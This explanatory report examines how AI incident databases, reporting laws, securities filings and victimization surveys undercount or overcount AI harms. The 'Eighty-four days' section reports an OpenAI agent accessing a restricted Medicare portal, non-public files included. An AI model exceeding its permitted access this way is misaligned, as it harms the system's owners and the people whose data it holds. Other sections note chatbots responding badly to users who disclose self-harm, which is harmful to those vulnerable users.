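# Measuring AI Harms That Schools, Employers and Platforms Do Not Report

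## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system led to harm or nearly did. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, police arresting the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, a student turning a classmate's photograph into a nude image, and hiring software rejecting applicants it should have passed. Several public databases collect such events, and journalists, legislators and researchers quote the totals as evidence of how much harm AI does. The totals include only reported events, so they miss any harm that nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed and kept quiet about. Schools, employers and online platforms are often the first to learn of a case, and they often have reasons not to report it.

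Most of the vocabulary for measuring unreported harms comes from epidemiologists and criminologists, who have long worked with incomplete records. In an invented school district with 10,000 students, 300 become the target of a sexual deepfake over one school year. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image, video or audio clip of a real person that someone made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Some students are targeted more than once, so there are 450 cases. The schools record 30 of them.

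- Prevalence is the share of a population that experienced a harm at least once in a stated period. Here it is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.
- Incidence is the number of harmful events in a stated period, so one person can count several times. Here it is 450.
- Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Here it is 10,000 students.
- The reporting rate is the share of real cases that end up in a given record: 30 out of 450, or about 6.7%.
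- The multiplier is one divided by the reporting rate, and it scales a count of reports up to an estimate of all cases. Here it is 15.

The difference between prevalence and incidence matters when anyone uses the multiplier. Fifteen times 30 gives 450 events. A newspaper that reported 450 victims would overstate the number of students affected by half.

In some of the 420 unrecorded cases, the student told no official body or never learned that the image existed (victim silence). In others, a teacher or administrator knew, or could have known, and did not record the case or pass it on (institutional silence).

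### One equation with three unknowns

The terms fit together in an identity:

> reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

The number of reported cases equals exposure times harm per exposure times the reporting rate. In the school district, 10,000 students times 0.045 cases per student gives 450 real cases, and a reporting rate of one in fifteen leaves 30 reported. The equation is true by definition, and it is useful for keeping track of the factors behind a count. A database supplies the count, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about danger has to find at least two of the three factors elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a raw count from any source mixes the three together.

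Suppose reports of some harm double in a year, from 100 to 200, while the number of real cases stays at 2,000. All that happened is that the reporting rate rose from 5% to 10%, perhaps because a helpline opened or a television programme told people where to complain. The multiplier fell from 20 to 10. An analyst who carried the old multiplier forward would estimate 4,000 cases and announce a crisis. Other histories produce the same doubling:

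| What happened | Exposure (uses) | Harm per 1,000 uses | Reporting rate | Real cases | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| People report more | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| People use the system more | 2 million | 2 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| The system becomes more dangerous | 1 million | 4 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| The system becomes safer, but use soars | 4 million | 1 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |

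A flat incident count can also mislead. If real cases double from 2,000 to 4,000 while the reporting rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, the count stays at 100.

### Where the entries come from

Two databases supply most of the figures in circulation. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the older and smaller one, and people edit it by hand. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant built the first collection by starting with links that two researchers had assembled, turning them into search terms, and reading whatever looked relevant on the first three pages of Google results. According to the same page, the collection should be treated as representative of "public incidents", meaning those covered by the popular or research press, and not of everything that went wrong.

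Anyone can now submit a report through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues found that by spring 2026 a small group of 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in incidents they come across while reading articles, rather than searching for them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) noted in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most frequent submitters were current or former editors, while most people had submitted a single report.

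The counts reflect the interests of those few people. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes the 148 entries that he and his fellow editors added between May and July 2026. At least 13 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had seen reports of manipulated videos around the Kosovo election, and then searched back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The same batch has 12 entries on synthetic sexual imagery and 5 on economic, employment and pricing harms worldwide. An editor who had spent that spring on school boards or employment tribunals would presumably have added a different mix of entries.

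The second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software collects the entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes in the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. A model then compares each new event with the ten most similar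 existing entries and merges it with one of them if they match.

The monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days after it happens, and the OECD concedes that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Legal and official responses take much longer, so a single death can produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles, unless the merging step combines them.

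By late November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached at least 1783, the number of an entry on its *Chatbot developers* page. The database had 1,460 incidents in the spring. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November, up from 14,530 in the spring. The two projects count different things, so the OECD's thoroughness and the AIID's caution don't fully explain the tenfold gap.

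### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass in turn to enter a public database.

The first filter, detection, requires that someone can notice the harm. Harm goes undetected when a student's image circulates in a group chat she cannot see, or when a job applicant receives an ordinary rejection letter. The second, attribution, requires somebody to recognise that AI played a part. The applicant may know that she lost the job but never learn that software ranked her. Recording requires someone to create a record that survives, and a head teacher who settles the matter in a conversation leaves none. Disclosure requires the record to reach a person who reports it outside the institution. Capture requires a database to pick up the report, which for both databases depends mostly on the press. The last filter, scope,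 requires the report to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Multiplying the pass rates in this table shows how quickly successive filters reduce the number of cases counted. The rates are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones. Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter, so multiplying them does not require the filters to be independent.

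| Filter | Private deepfake at a school: pass rate | Left of 1,000 | Robotaxi crash with injuries: pass rate | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 800 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 50% | 400 | 90% | 900 |
| Recording | 50% | 200 | 100% | 900 |
| Disclosure | 40% | 80 | 100% | 900 |
| Capture | 25% | 20 | 90% | 810 |
| Scope | 90% | 18 | 100% | 810 |

The deepfakes have a reporting rate of 1.8%, so the reported count has to be multiplied by about 56 to estimate the total. No single filter's rate looks alarming, but the losses compound. Even if every filter let through 80% of cases, only 26% would pass all of them.

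The two columns also show why it is risky to rank harms by their counts. A city with 1,000 such deepfakes and 10 such crashes would add 18 deepfake entries and 8 crash entries to the database. A reader would conclude that the problems were of similar size, when the deepfakes are a hundred times as common as the crashes. If schools began to disclose 80% of the cases they record instead of 40%, the deepfake count would double to 36 even if the number of victims stayed the same.

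According to Mengesha and colleagues, harms are easily recorded as incidents when they are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and when they affect an identifiable, vocal, English-speaking person in a regulated sector. Their examples are a fatal crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Cases of algorithmic bias that surface through lawsuits have a middling chance of being recorded, and slow, diffuse harms rarely are. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single person can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

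The databases' contents fit this account. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the OECD monitor, the AIID and a third repository, AIAAIC. It acknowledges that growing dependency on a chatbot or chronic emotional distress seldom produces a reportable event, and that every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. None of the entries contains a child's own account. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them there.

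### Entries that count too much

Databases also overcount. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the early September 2026 versions of the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, removed OECD events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and merged records of the same incident. This left 9,001 distinct incidents, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The OECD counted about 17,629 entries in its monitor that month. Some of the difference is overlap with the other two databases, and much of the rest is hazards and duplicates.

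On 9 and 10 November 2026 the monitor added hazards including a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, Norway's restrictions on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. All three fit the OECD's definition of a hazard. The monitor's total of 18,935 includes them, so anyone who cites it as a number of "AI incidents" is counting them as harms.

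Composite stories, which report a pattern or a statistic rather than a single event, cause a different problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of the increase in conversations, and one of them was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

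Even careful editors cannot make every entry the same size. One AIID entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers one boy whom a humanoid robot kicked at a demonstration. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to label families as tax frauds. An editor can file the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and it has no obvious start or end date. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts track who publishes and that none of them estimates incidence or prevalence.

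Mengesha and colleagues still think that a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because underreporting is so severe. That seems right for harms the press ignores, but less so for harms it follows closely. When they searched the OECD monitor for the same chatbot conversations, they got 77 matches for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories, so a lower bound has to come from the cleaned list.

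### Why a rising line is weak evidence

The best-known chart of AI incidents, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), plots AIID entries per year from 2012 to 2024 and shows an increase. According to a note beside it, the source relies on media reports, the true number is probably higher, and editors keep revising the counts for past years.

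Because databases add many incidents late, the most recent part of any chart of incidents over time is too low when it is published and rises afterwards. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when it was recorded, the median delay was 117 days, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 485 days. The AIID's batch from summer 2026 includes the failure of an earthquake warning system in Turkey in February 2023. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for these delays with a method from disease surveillance, which estimates the distribution of delays and uses it to predict how many recent incidents have yet to appear. It also uses Google search trends to separate bursts of public attention from changes in the underlying risk.

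The chatbot example shows how far an incident count can diverge from the actual danger. OECD entries that matched the question rose almost tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the real US figures from usage statistics and OpenAI's published data on its own models. By their estimate, conversations in which people sought help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Entries per harmful conversation rose nearly sixfold, which reflects press attention, lawsuits and duplicates.

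The levels in that estimate are not very reliable. OpenAI graded its own models, on conversations that it described as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also applies OpenAI's figures to every rival chatbot, including the companion apps that teenagers favour. The rise in total harm is more believable. The number of conversations tripled, so total harm would have fallen only if the rate of bad responses had dropped by more than two-thirds. In the estimate, it dropped by less than half.

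Counts would still reveal trends if the reporting rate stayed constant, because the rate would cancel when one year's count is divided by another's. Mengesha and colleagues assume this when they argue that trends are more reliable than levels. The assumption is hard to defend for AI incidents. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier entries. Press interest in AI has also fluctuated, and dividing by the volume of AI news does not fully correct for this. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also falls when coverage of product launches increases.

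*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, identifies two opposing biases in the AIID. Growing attention to AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, though only as a suspicion. If that is right, recorded incidents are rising more slowly than actual incidents.

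## Why do institutions stay silent, and do reporting duties help?

In the earlier example of an invented school district with 450 deepfake cases, suppose that in 360 cases the student told nobody in authority and no member of staff had any way of knowing. Those 360 are victim silence. Staff learned of the other 90. They settled 60 with a quiet talk or a telephone call home, recorded 30, and sent 10 of those 30 records to the district office. Institutional silence covers the 60 cases that staff knew about but never recorded and the 20 that they recorded but did not send to the district.

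Each group of cases needs a different remedy. An inspector can find the 20 by reading the schools' files, but she would have to interview staff to find the 60, because those cases were never written down. The 360 can be found only by asking the students. A rule requiring schools to submit every file would raise the district's count from 10 to 30 but still miss 420 cases.

Counts of AI harms depend on institutions because people mostly complain to the business they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If people behave the same way with AI products, the company that runs a chatbot will hear of far more problems than any regulator.

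Little of that knowledge becomes public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents and finds that victims and other members of the public disclosed the largest share, while developers and the organisations using AI rarely disclosed incidents. The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, so the study misses cases that a company reported privately to a regulator.

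### What an institution saves by keeping quiet

McGregor (2026) founded the AI Incident Database eight years ago, and companies hardly contribute to it. The first reason he gives in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* is lawsuits. Anyone who sues for damages has to show a harm, and a company's log of AI incidents is a list of harms that its own engineers wrote down. During discovery in American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents, so a frank account of what failed and why may become the plaintiff's best evidence. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about two thousand similar suits were pending. McGregor doesn't estimate how many records companies avoid creating, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

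Companies do collect much of the same information under other names, such as user complaints and bug reports. McGregor calls these "incident analogues". A company can therefore truthfully say that it has no AI incidents on file even if its support desk has received thousands of complaints. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might well make products safer, but it would not give outsiders any incidents to count.

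In *Is Relying on Title IX a Mistake?*, a 2016 article on the US law against sex discrimination in education, Yung considers a case in which one student accuses another of sexual assault. The accused student may sue the university if it punishes him, and the accuser may sue if it does not. A hearing creates a written record that either student could use in court, so a university that fears litigation has a reason to resolve the matter without one. A later audit of the files would not reveal this kind of institutional silence, because there would be no hearing record to find.

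Reputation also gives schools a reason to stay silent. Cantalupo writes in *Institution-Specific Victimization Surveys* that schools that ignore sexual violence receive fewer reports and look safer, while schools that encourage victims to come forward look more dangerous. Universities compete for applicants, and few parents see a high number of reported assaults as a good sign. Yung quotes a Pennsylvania campaigner who does, and who advises choosing the university with the most reports because it is probably the one that takes the problem seriously.

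Individual employees have their own motives for staying silent. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention?* (2015) lists several for university staff: low numbers of reports help their careers, some believe false accusations are common, and a cluster of reports may bring a federal investigation with far larger penalties than those for inaccurate statistics.

### Innocent reasons

Institutions sometimes have legitimate reasons not to disclose a case. American schools, with some exceptions, may not release identifiable student records without consent, which is a good reason for a head teacher to tell a reporter nothing. It is a weaker reason for leaving the case out of an anonymous total, although in a small school a total of one may identify the child.

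Staff may also doubt whether a case counts. A teacher who sees a nude image on a phone may not know whether AI made it, and a form that offers only "bullying" or "misuse of device" will not record that AI was involved. Sexual assault on campus often comes down to two conflicting accounts, which makes it easier to dismiss for lack of evidence than other crimes, according to *Professor*, a University of Kansas news release about Yung's research. Some AI developers have no channel for reports of harm, according to Wei and Heim, and the forms that exist do not always ask what happened.

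Sometimes no single organisation knows enough to report a harm. For example, an employer sees that its hiring software rejected certain people but cannot inspect the model, while the vendor can inspect the model but has no contact with the applicants.

Managers may also sincerely believe that the problem lies elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of 647 college presidents that Yung cites, 32% agreed that sexual assault was prevalent at American colleges, and 6% agreed that it was prevalent at their own. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether such doubt is sincere or convenient. For example, a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, received a tip in 2023 about AI-made nude images of its students and did not take it to the police. Motives matter less for measuring harm than for assigning blame, because the case is missing from the data either way.

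### What happened when auditors arrived

The best evidence on how much institutions underreport comes from campus crime statistics. The Clery Act, a 1990 US law, requires colleges that receive federal aid to publish the number of reported crimes of certain types on or near campus. The Department of Education can audit these figures, and an audit gives a university a temporary reason to count carefully. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor, used the audits as a natural experiment in *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015). He compared each audited university with itself before, during and after the audit, so that lasting differences between universities would not distort the result.

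Yung studied the 269 universities with at least 10,000 students, 31 of which the department audited between 2001 and 2012. Reported sexual assaults at those 31 rose by about 44% on average during the audits, then fell back to a level statistically indistinguishable from the starting point, even at universities that had paid fines. Reports of burglary, robbery and aggravated assault did not change significantly. PreventConnect puts the rise in these other crimes at closer to 10%, which is compatible with Yung's finding if the rise was within normal year-to-year variation.

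The headline of the University of Kansas release has universities underreporting sexual assault "by as much as 44 percent". That takes the percentage of the wrong number. If a university reports 100 assaults in an ordinary year and 144 under audit, the 44 extra cases are 44% of the ordinary count but only 31% of the fuller one:

> 44 ÷ 144 ≈ 0.31

About 31% of the audit-level count was missing in ordinary years, so the reporting rate at this step was about 69% and the multiplier was 1.44.

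Campus Safety Magazine's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) raises the possibility that universities overcounted sexual assaults under audit, instead of undercounting them the rest of the time. A nervous administrator might include doubtful cases in the return to be safe. She would presumably do the same with doubtful burglaries, and burglary counts did not jump. But sexual assault leaves more room for judgement than burglary does, so it is easier to overcount. The data cannot rule out some overcounting, and any overcounting would push the missing share below 31%.

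Reports may have risen during audits because more victims came forward. Audits rarely attract publicity, so most students would not have known that one was under way. The events leading up to an audit are a more plausible cause. *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015), the American Psychological Association's release on the study, reports that local complaints about the handling of violent crime triggered most of the audits. A notorious case might encourage other victims to speak, or an audit might coincide with an unusually bad year, and either would produce a rise and a fall without any dishonesty by the university. Yung checked crime reported to police around the campuses and found no similar rise. This makes a local crime wave unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a change in students' willingness to report.

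The role of complaints also limits how far the result extends. Universities that provoke complaints are probably worse at counting than the other 238, though a few of the 31 entered the study through random selection and some showed no jump. The University of Kansas release still applies the 44% to universities in general. I would read that figure as a finding about institutions that somebody already had reason to suspect.

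Penn State is the extreme case. Its reported rate of sexual assault had been typical of large universities until 2011, when the news broke that Jerry Sandusky had sexually abused children. Federal officials then remade the university's reporting practices, and Yung found that the reported rate rose by 1,389% in two years. If the whole rise came from better counting, 93% of cases had been missing from the earlier figures. But some of the rise must have come from more victims coming forward, because the scandal was national news for months.

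Yung's figure covers only cases that reached a university but that it did not count. It misses every student who told no official, and nearly all off-campus assaults, since most of the universities reported none of those in any year. *The Value and Validity of Self-Reported Survey Data on the Rape Experiences of College Students* (Langton, Berzofsky and colleagues, 2022) used a confidential survey to estimate that 770 completed rapes took place on nine college campuses in one academic year. Victims had told the school or campus police about roughly 60 of them, and the colleges' official returns for 2014 showed 40.

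| Step | Cases | Multiplier to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Rapes on campus, survey estimate | 770 | |
| Victim told the school or campus police | 60 | 12.8 |
| College counted it in its official return | 40 | 1.5 |

The official count of 40 rapes is a third below the survey's estimate of 60, close to Yung's 31%. The match is weak evidence, because the survey's margin of error runs from 30 to 90. The colleges would have hidden nothing if the true figure were 30, and more than half if it were 90. Langton and colleagues conclude that these nine colleges may not have suppressed anything. That is a fair reading, though colleges that agree to such a survey are unlikely to be the ones with most to hide. Either way, far more cases went uncounted because victims stayed silent. Correcting the official count for institutional silence alone would raise it to about 60 and still leave out some 700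 cases.

### Nine campuses in ten with no rapes

The American Association of University Women, an advocacy group, analyzed official national returns and found that 89% of colleges reported no rapes in 2015 (*89 Percent of Colleges Reported Zero Incidents of Rape in 2015*, 2017). Many of the roughly 11,000 campuses are tiny, but size does not fully explain the result, because 73% of the 4,000 or so campuses with at least 250 students also reported none (WIA Report, *In 2015, 89 Percent of All Colleges and Universities Reported Zero Incidents*).

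Some of the zeros were late returns. *Here's the real reason 9 out of 10 colleges report no rapes* (Paquette, 2015), in the Washington Post, reported that a spokesperson for the association had confirmed counting late returns as zeros in the equivalent figure for 2014, which was 91%. The analysis of 2015 data came out in spring 2017, when fewer returns should still have been outstanding, and its result was almost the same. Late returns therefore probably account for only a small share of the zeros.

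A school can also truthfully report zero rapes because victims didn't come forward. According to the Department of Justice's *Understanding campus climate survey validation study final technical report*, only 7% of rapes in the survey reached any school official. If a campus has five rapes a year and each has a 7% chance of reaching an official, the chance that none does is 0.93^5, so about 70% of such campuses would report no rapes even if they recorded every report they received. A zero is therefore useless as a measure of campus safety, and readers can't tell from it whether the victims or the school kept quiet.

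### What a duty to report can do

The Clery Act is a mature reporting duty, with an annual return, legal definitions and fines. The missing third in Yung's study went unreported despite it, because the penalties were too weak. With 31 audits among 269 large universities over twelve years, the chance of an audit in a given year was about 1%. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation. Even if every audit found the omission and led to the full fine, leaving out one case carried an expected cost of roughly $340 a year, which is very little compared with the damage from a lawsuit or a bad headline.

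Reporting duties have worked better in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug and device regulator's database, come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. They also summarise a 2023 study by Kesari of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. It seems likelier that identity theft itself fell than that victims complained less, because a law that brings breaches into the open should, if anything, prompt more complaints.

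Gaps and vague terms in a reporting duty let companies avoid it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Carmakers used vague rules on safety defects to deny that a fault was related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault. New York City gives employers similar room by letting them judge whether a hiring tool falls under its audit law.

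Automated vehicles are the clearest AI example of a reporting duty. Since June 2021, a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was in use. Companies originally had one day to report serious crashes, which a 2025 amendment extended to five. Under the order, crashes can be recorded without a victim complaining or a journalist taking an interest, but companies can report only the crashes they detect. A company whose cars transmit data after every impact learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so the more diligent company can look more dangerous. The crash counts also come without the miles driven, so calculating crash rates requires mileage data from another source.

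A company can report an incident and leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits within the month, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and in 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over the reports.

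A count of crashes would still have included this one, but the omission hid what the software did, which safety engineers need to know. The omission came to light largely because there was video from the car, and a conversation in a school office leaves no comparable record.

### The new AI laws

Legislators have since written duties for AI in general. Their thresholds are high, and the reports mostly go to officials.

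| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most compute-intensive models | "Critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office, with an anonymised annual summary for the public |
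| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |

The European rule is the broadest, because a breach of fundamental rights can include discrimination by hiring software, which the Act classes as high-risk. An employer that discovers a serious incident must also inform the provider. The duty applies to little so far, however, because an amendment has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

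SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A student's fake nude photograph of a classmate would not ordinarily trigger any of the three laws, and a chatbot's bad advice to one unhappy teenager would not ordinarily trigger the two American ones. These laws may produce a good deal of information about rare disasters, but they cover almost none of the common harms at schools, workplaces and platforms.

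Secrecy also limits how much reporting duties help. European providers report to authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. Full compliance would inform the regulator but would not change public incident counts unless the authorities published totals.

H.R. 9333, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would be broader. McGregor describes it as an attempt to define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and near misses to catastrophes, and to open a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures. He expects a hard political fight because data on harms can increase the liability of powerful companies. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, where they already have working systems and companies object less.

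Voluntary reporting has one famous success, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports since 1975. Staff have little to fear from reporting because NASA, which runs the system, removes names and does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim add that a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. They argue that a single system can rarely support both learning and punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting candidly. Voluntary reporting also has a drawback for measurement, since even a large number of reports does not show what share of incidents is reported.

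### Eighty-four days

Late disclosure also distorts the figures, and the delay can last months. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The public heard about it roughly two weeks after that. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

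Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. The 84 days count as institutional silence only from when someone at OpenAI noticed the intrusion, because until then the company had failed to detect it. Emails and texts between officials show delays in Canberra too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Public bodies can have their own reasons to avoid bad news, and Wei and Heim warn that regulators may hesitate to invite reports that reflect poorly on them.

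The new American laws probably would not have helped. California's 15-day limit is much shorter than 84 days, but nobody died or was injured, and an intrusion into a statistics portal falls well short of a catastrophe. A definition based on the size of the harm will usually exclude such events. If AI resembles medicine, these low-harm events are also the most frequent. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm.

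### What companies tell their investors

Securities law offers a different route to disclosure, backed by legal liability. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. This requirement may help, since injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether AI harms appear in SEC filings by checking what the companies behind their 1,901 matched incidents had filed before and after each one.

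In half the cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies left out a third of system failures, such as crashes and false outputs, and 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies with long lists of risks could match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, and the difference remained. Their explanation is that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. Tesla, which faces regulators and lawsuits over its driver assistance, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

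The share of incidents with no matching disclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but much of the matching language is general. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. After incidents whose risk type a company had already disclosed, 45% of the relevant passages stayed word for word the same, and another 44% changed without saying anything new about the risk. A company can therefore warn every year that its AI might cause harm without ever admitting that it has.

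Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Treating this as a reporting rate, and multiplying company reports by 58 to estimate the total, would be wrong for two reasons. Securities law does not require companies to list incidents, so most omissions broke no rule. All 1,901 incidents were also already in a public database, so the comparison excludes any that only the company knew about.

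Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving AI systems they supplied, but in 24% of incidents involving systems they only deployed. Most employers and nearly all schools deploy AI systems supplied by others, and schools do not file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents in the collection, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

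## What do victimization surveys find that official records miss?

Police records, like school files, leave out victims who told nobody. Criminologists addressed this with the victimization survey, which asks a sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they reported it.

The largest and longest-running victimization survey is the US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. By the 1960s criminologists knew of a "dark figure" of crimes that never reached the police. *Surveying Victims*, a National Academies review, reports that scattered studies, mostly European, suggested this figure might be both large and highly selective. The selectivity is the bigger problem, because if police heard about a random half of all crimes, their files would still show who was at risk and where. A commission set up under President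 Johnson ran trial surveys, and the first national survey began in July 1972, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. According to *Second Major Redesign of the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS)*, its appeal was that victims' own accounts avoid the social and bureaucratic filters that shape official records.

### How the survey works

The National Crime Victimization Survey samples counties and metropolitan areas, then addresses within them. In a typical year it covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). An address stays in the sample for three and a half years. Interviewers contact it every six months, seven times in all, and try to speak to everyone aged 12 or over. The first interview is usually in person, and many later ones are by telephone. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement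 for National Crime Victimization Survey* puts the average interview at 34 minutes and the cost of the 2026 round at about $55 million.

Each interview begins with screening questions meant only to help respondents recall events. The National Academies' *Procedures and Operations of the National Crime Victimization Survey* reproduces the 2005 wording. Interviewers read out lists of places (at work or school, in a parking lot) and weapons (a gun, a baseball bat, a frying pan) rather than simply asking whether the respondent had been the victim of a crime. They also listed people, such as a neighbour or a relative, because people often don't think of incidents committed by someone they know. The question on attacks and threats ended with "Please mention it even if you are not certain it was a crime." Near the end, the interviewer asked whether anything had happened that the respondent thought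 was a crime but did not report.

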